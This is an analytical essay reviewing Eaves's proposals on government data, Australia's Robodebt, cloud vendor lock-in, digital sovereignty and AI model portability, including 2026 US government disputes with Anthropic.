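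There is little on record from Eaves about these subjects after 2020. The closest later statement is in the curriculum paper, where he and his co-authors write that public leaders have often delegated technology choices to experts but "cannot delegate the accountability". That is a good principle, but it doesn't specify who must explain a decision to the person it harms or who can reverse it.

### Robodebt

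Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test for Eaves's advice on data, staff and pace. Starting in 2016, the government used an automated system to find people it had supposedly overpaid in benefits. The system spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

Suppose she earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The system averaged her yearly total of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. This made it look as if she had hidden A$13,000 while on benefits, and she owed a debt unless she could prove otherwise. The law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so an average could not establish that anyone owed anything. Tusikov and Haggart report that the scheme wrongly identified 450,000 people and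 led to at least three suicides, and that the government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation.

Fortnightly payroll records would have helped by making averaging unnecessary, but even accurate yearly figures could produce a false debt. The scheme also depended on matching tax and welfare records. A data exchange makes such matching easier, so the connected systems that Eaves recommends can apply an unlawful rule as efficiently as a lawful one.

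Better-trained staff might have noticed the mistake, but some people did notice it and the government kept using the method. A royal commission found that government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law. Members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals later ruled against the method in individual cases. Eaves and colleagues themselves cite research on "willful ignorance" among public servants and their leaders, a problem that technology training is unlikely to fix.

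Slower adoption would have hurt fewer people before the scheme ended, but the fast-follower rule gives no reason to reject the scheme, because matching records and dividing by 26 were both old techniques.

The legal basis that Eaves and Rashid asked for is the most suitable check, provided that someone outside the agency can enforce it. That probably means an oversight body with the power to halt a scheme, and a duty on the agency to prove a debt before demanding money. Eaves has proposed such a body for facial recognition, but not those powers. Automation can make the body's work easier. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, notes that designers can make automated processes leave a good audit trail. Investigators could then find everyone affected by a faulty rule, which is much harder when thousands of officials each use their own judgement.

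### Proving what is real

Eaves also worries about falsehoods from outside government, and expects AI to make truth "harder and harder to sustain". He adds that governments fail when their version of the truth strays too far from the facts.

As one remedy, he suggests that news organizations record every image and video they publish in a ledger they control. Despite his doubts about blockchain, he is surprised that *The Globe and Mail* and *The New York Times* don't do this. He gives no technical details, but in one simple design, the newspaper would compute a short digital fingerprint of each file and publish it in a list. When a reader receives a video attributed to the newspaper, her software would compute the video's fingerprint and check it against the list. If anyone had altered the file, the fingerprints would differ. Since the newspaper runs the list, it wouldn't need a blockchain.

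An exact fingerprint also changes when someone crops or compresses a video, so the software would need a way to recognize harmless edits. A missing entry proves little, because most genuine footage comes from witnesses who don't keep a ledger. A match shows only who published a file. Governments could use the same method to help people spot forged official letters, but a Robodebt notice would have passed the check because the government had sent it.

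## Buying AI without depending on one supplier

A government with good records and capable staff still rents most of its AI, and the computers that run it, from private companies. Eaves's advice on how to do this without depending on one supplier comes from his work on cloud computing, which means renting storage and processing power over the internet. In *The Path to a Sovereign Tech Stack*, Eaves (2025) says governments should ask "Can we move our workloads?" instead of "Can we own our stack?" A workload is a program together with the data it needs, and the stack is every layer of technology from the power supply up to the finished service.

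Eaves is mainly worried about the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. These three held almost two thirds of the world cloud market in 2025, according to the House of Lords Library. *Cloud Is a Competitiveness Question* (Eaves, 2026) says three US firms hold 85 per cent of the Canadian market, citing a report Eaves wrote with Curtis McCord of the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project.

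### How customers get locked in

Vendor lock-in means depending on one supplier because leaving would take too much money, time or skill. It can start with something as basic as storage. Amazon launched its storage service, S3, in 2006. When Microsoft launched Azure two years later, it designed its own storage, which was incompatible with S3. Eaves calls this the "original sin" of cloud computing.

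A program saves a file to Amazon's S3 storage service by sending a command in Amazon's format. If a second provider accepts the same commands, a customer who wants to leave can copy the files across and change the address and password in the program's settings. If the second provider uses different commands, programmers have to find and rewrite every part of the program that saves or reads a file, then test it all again. They also have to learn the new system, because knowing one company's cloud doesn't make them experts in another's.

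Platform services cause more trouble. These are ready-made functions, such as databases or message queues, that spare developers from writing their own. Eaves advised a government agency that tried to limit lock-in by using AWS only for computing and storage. Whenever a project needed something more, staff could write it themselves at great expense or use Amazon's version for far less, and Eaves calls the financial logic of using Amazon's "irresistible".

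Some invented figures show why. Suppose writing a function costs $500,000, while renting Amazon's version costs $20,000 a year. Over ten years, renting saves $300,000 per function, or $9 million for 30 functions. If replacing each one later costs $200,000, leaving Amazon costs $6 million, so Amazon can raise its prices by nearly that much before the agency would save money by leaving. Even then, the agency is $3 million better off than if it had written all 30 functions itself. Its staff were probably right to give in, and a stricter ban would have wasted money. The agency needed ready-made functions that it could move to another supplier.

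Contracts can lock customers in, as well as software. *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) describes private discounts for customers who commit to spending a certain amount. A customer with such a contract may lose money by leaving, even if the move is easy.

### Two remedies

Eaves's first remedy is a rule that any cloud provider selling to governments must offer S3-compatible storage, certified by a national standards body. Microsoft could keep its own system if it also offered a compatible one. He chooses S3 because many providers already copy it, which makes it a de facto standard. The rule would also apply to domestic suppliers, and several countries could adopt it with little coordination.

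This would be cheap and useful, but storage is the easier part of the problem. Google's storage already accepts many S3 commands, but customers still find Google Cloud hard to leave. Amazon also controls S3 and can change it. Eaves concedes that nobody has settled how governments should jointly run shared standards.

His second remedy is for governments to define open versions of the platform services they need most, which any provider could run. He points to Britain's Pay, Notify and Forms, shared components that many public services already use, and to India's Digit, a platform for local government. This addresses the cause of the agency's dilemma, but somebody has to maintain the software for decades. Britain's Government Digital Service once ran an open-source hosting platform, GOV.UK PaaS, on top of AWS, and closed it in 2023. Eaves's plan needs long-term infrastructure funding. Krewer,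 in *Looking for an Exit*, asks whether the EU will fund open digital resources in this way as well as through innovation programmes.

### Railways, JEDI and Digit

Eaves's main precedent is the railways. They once used tracks of different widths, or gauges, so workers had to move goods from one train to another where two networks met. In 1846 Britain's Parliament required new lines to use the most common gauge. In the United States, an 1863 law set the gauge of the federally funded Pacific railway, and in 1886 workers in the South converted, by his figure, 14,000 miles of track in about 36 hours.

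The history is more complicated than that. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its broad gauge until 1892. The southern conversion came 23 years after the American law, and the companies organized it through a cartel because they wanted to connect with the northern network. The work was also simple, since crews mostly had to move one rail three inches. The economist Daniel Gross found that the change shifted traffic from steamships to the railways but did not lower freight rates, which he attributes to the cartel. The precedent is therefore good evidence that an industry can adopt a common standard quickly, but not that customers will then pay less. That is a concern in cloud computing, where three companies hold most of the market.

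Eaves's other big example is JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. He says it would have nudged the industry towards standards. Companies could bid jointly if their services worked together, and if one company won alone, its rivals would probably have had to become compatible with it to get military work later. He says this prospect "terrified" some providers, who fought JEDI with lawsuits and lobbying. The biggest difficulty, in his account, was keeping the government aligned as the presidency changed.

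The lawsuits suggest a more ordinary explanation, which is that the companies were competing for the work. Oracle, one of the smaller cloud providers, objected to the plan for a single winner and alleged conflicts of interest involving Amazon. After Microsoft won in 2019, Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump had improperly turned the Pentagon against it. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying its needs had changed, and later divided the work among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Amazon had wanted the contract, which would have given it the chance to set the standard. Fear of a rival's standard may have made the companies fight harder, but Eaves offers no evidence for it. The change of president came after litigation had delayed the project for more than a year.

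JEDI might also have made lock-in worse. A single winner would have had up to ten years to fill the military's systems with its own platform services, and rivals would have been compatible only if they chose to copy those services. Eaves's S3 rule is better because it makes compatibility a condition of the sale.

Indian local governments can download Digit and run it themselves, or use a version hosted by someone else. Eaves says they can switch providers "with minimal friction", but he doesn't name a government that has done so. He also says South Africa built its MyMzansi app in weeks rather than years by using open platforms like Digit. That supports his case for reusing components, but it is little evidence of how easily South Africa could change suppliers.

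### The case against owning everything

Many governments want digital sovereignty, meaning control over the digital systems they rely on, or at least freedom from coercion through them. Eaves prefers the word "agency". He and Mike Bracken, who founded Britain's Government Digital Service, made that case in *The Service Gap*, a 2025 article for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. They argue that Europe should start with services people badly want, since these create the demand a network needs to grow. Public Digital (2025), Bracken's consultancy, concludes from this that Europe should use its purchasing power to demand that existing suppliers provide interoperability, so that systems from different makers work together.

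Eaves objects to a fully sovereign stack partly because it is expensive, and the cost spreads because nearly every business uses the cloud. *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum* (Whyman, 2025), written for the Washington think tank CSIS, also links sovereign controls to higher costs, slower growth and less innovation. Eaves also fears that governments will turn to local telecoms companies whose niche systems are just as hard to leave. He and McCord call the Canadian version "maplewashed" dependency.

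A third objection is about resilience. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre took down 647 services and destroyed about 858 terabytes of working documents. Eaves's post on data localization contrasts this with Estonia, which keeps copies of core data in Luxembourg. But South Korea lost the files because it had no backup, and a second copy in another Korean city would have saved them. The fire shows the risk of relying on one building. War is a better reason to store data abroad, and Eaves mentions Ukraine's bombed data centres.

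Finally, he says most countries could never afford a sovereign stack, and a policy that leaves out 50 to 100 or more countries is "hardly a solution". This is persuasive for South Africa or Indonesia, but it gives Europe no reason not to build one. Eaves is also inconsistent about Europe, writing both that sovereign stacks "work for" it and that they may be prohibitively expensive for every country.

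Bria, one of Eaves's opponents, works at the same institute and argues in *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty* that Europe must either accept permanent dependency or build democratic digital systems of its own. Bria initiated EuroStack, a campaign to build them. Clingendael, a Dutch institute, wants open-source infrastructure under local control and dismisses American companies' "sovereign cloud" products as "digital sovereignty washing". Eaves agrees with much of this criticism of the products. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever they store it, so moving data to one of these providers' local data centres doesn't put it out of reach.

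Eaves and his opponents disagree less than their slogans suggest. He says he is "not opposed" to domestic capacity and is arguing only about priority. His opponents also want interoperability, and the record of Gaia-X, Europe's earlier attempt at a common cloud, gives them reason to listen to him. The AI Now Institute's *A Public-Interest Digital Industrial Strategy*, which is sympathetic to EuroStack, says Gaia-X had limited success. Eaves attributes this to its reliance on new, voluntary standards that buyers had not backed.

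### From cloud to AI models

Eaves has applied this argument to the cloud services that AI runs on. His report with McCord, covered in BNN Bloomberg's *Canada’s AI cloud dependence continues to grow* (2026), warns that AI could deepen Canada's dependence on a few cloud companies. It calls for portability, meaning cheap and easy movement between suppliers. Applying the argument to the AI models themselves extends his view.

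A developer can often switch AI models by changing a few lines of settings, because many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI made popular, much as storage companies copied the interface of Amazon's S3. Open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained model for anyone to download, reduce dependence on a supplier further, because a government can run its own copy on any suitable computers.

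A system's behaviour is much harder to move to a new supplier. Suppose a benefits agency tests its assistant on 2,000 cases and the model gets 97 per cent right. A rival model also scores 97 per cent, but its 60 mistakes are on different cases. If the agency switched, 60 cases that used to come out right would come out wrong. At a million cases a year, that would be 30,000 cases. The agency would have to rewrite its instructions to the model, check the new errors and perhaps get fresh approval.

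Small differences in reliability between models compound in agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in many steps. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task, an agent completes all 20 steps of a task about 82 per cent of the time. With a model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, that falls to about 67 per cent.

Tuned models are even harder to move. If an agency pays a supplier to train a closed model further on the agency's own cases, it can keep the cases but usually can't take the model to another supplier. Connections to the agency's records may also rely on one cloud's sign-in and permissions, which brings back the old problem of depending on one platform.

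AI models that write code can also do much of the rewriting that once made it so expensive to change clouds, though people still have to test the result. According to SiliconANGLE, the design software company Canva cut its cost per task by about 90 per cent by replacing expensive outside models with its own and sending each task to a suitable model. A government without in-house skill would find this much harder than Canva, which takes in over $900 million a quarter and has engineers who can do it.

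The AI equivalent of Eaves's S3 rule would require suppliers to accept a common request format and let the agency export its instructions, test cases and logs. The agency should own the test cases in particular, because without them it can't tell whether a replacement is good enough.

### Two disputes over Anthropic

Two events in 2026 show which dangers portability can reduce. Anthropic, an American AI company, refused to let the US Defense Department use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In March the department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" (Arab News, *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, 2026), which would bar Pentagon contractors from doing business with Anthropic.

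Agencies had six months to phase out Claude, but this was not simple, and the administration later allowed some use to continue. Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?*, explain that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon build Claude into products widely used across the government. An agency could therefore buy from three companies and still depend on one model. They also count software written with Claude as a source of dependence, which is less convincing because such software would keep running if Anthropic disappeared.

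Portability would have let the Pentagon move to another supplier sooner. The department would still have depended on that supplier, though, because the maker of another closed model could also change it or refuse particular uses.

The second event affected foreign governments. The Eurogroup's record of its 11 June meeting shows that Eaves introduced a discussion of technological sovereignty among Europe's finance ministers. The next day the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off the newest versions, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all customers, and at its request AWS revoked access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026).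 The department lifted the order on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile.

The practical damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A French ministry with a portable system could have switched to one of those, or to a model from OpenAI or Google. But all three companies are subject to US government orders. If the next order covered every advanced American model, being able to switch among them would not help the ministry. Five days after the order, the *Franco-German Joint Paper on Digital Sovereignty* (2026) called for reducing critical dependencies.

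Eaves sees this problem in cloud computing. He writes that if a government orders a parent company to stop serving a country, the company's data centre there "goes dark just the same". He says a domestic champion may protect against such a "kill switch", and he also recommends mixing several kinds of storage to cover different threats. For AI, that would mean having at least one usable model beyond the reach of the government a country is worried about.

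One way to avoid depending on one supplier is to build AI. In *Why Europe Needs Its Own AI Infrastructure*, Diane Coyle, who has written with Eaves on shared infrastructure, supports a commercially driven public-private effort, partly because American models increasingly project an American view of the world. Switching from one American supplier to another would not solve that problem. In *Digital sovereignty*, Berjon says that a proposal for middle powers to found a public AI company together, modelled on Airbus, deserves consideration.

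A cheaper way is to download an open-weight model. No government can recall a copy that is already running on someone else's computers. Rohozinski (2026) points out in *Sovereignty by Download* that Kimi K2.6, which briefly led the open-weight rankings in April 2026, was Chinese. A country that used it would still depend on Beijing for later versions, and might need to check it for bias or hidden flaws. As a backup for essential services, though, an older model that works is much better than a newer one that can no longer be used. A government could keep an open-weight model ready on domestic hardware and practise switching to it once a year.

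America's allies are still buying from American suppliers. In September, AWS became the first cloud provider that NATO approved to handle sensitive data for all its members (Tucker, 2026, *NATO’s thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*). Eaves has argued that his strategy would suit NATO particularly well. An approval like this is a good opportunity for a large buyer to insist on compatibility.

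### Policy hidden in contracts

Goodwin and Salem think the Pentagon dispute exposed a problem with making policy through procurement, one that has little to do with switching suppliers. When an AI system helps make decisions, its settings and permitted uses are partly policy choices, and officials now make them largely through procurement. When a US agency makes a rule, it must usually publish a draft and take public comments. Procurement lacks many of these safeguards, and political appointees can dominate it more easily.

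If a welfare agency buys a system that flags suspicious claims, someone has to choose the score at which a claim goes to an investigator. If a lower threshold doubles the number of people under investigation, that choice affects claimants as much as many regulations do, but it may appear only in a technical annex to the contract. The public learned about the limits on Claude because Anthropic and the department fell out. If Anthropic had quietly agreed to the department's terms, few people outside would have known there was a choice.

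Goodwin and Salem want Congress to bar contractors from supplying AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, or to make the department certify that it isn't using AI for them. They cite as a precedent a 2019 law that restricted purchases from certain Chinese companies. In the longer run, they want civil servants to design and develop the AI tools that government needs instead of relying on private companies' models. Building the most advanced models would be very expensive, and a model built by the state could still carry out a policy that nobody had debated, so public limits on use seem more important than who builds the model.

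Portability can even weaken a check on government, because a government that can replace its supplier in a week has little reason to accept that supplier's refusal. This is welcome when a company is using its position to dictate public policy, but in the Pentagon's case the refusal was also protecting people from surveillance. Eaves's plan would give governments more choice, so limits on what they may choose would have to come from legislation and published contract terms, which his writing on the cloud does not cover.
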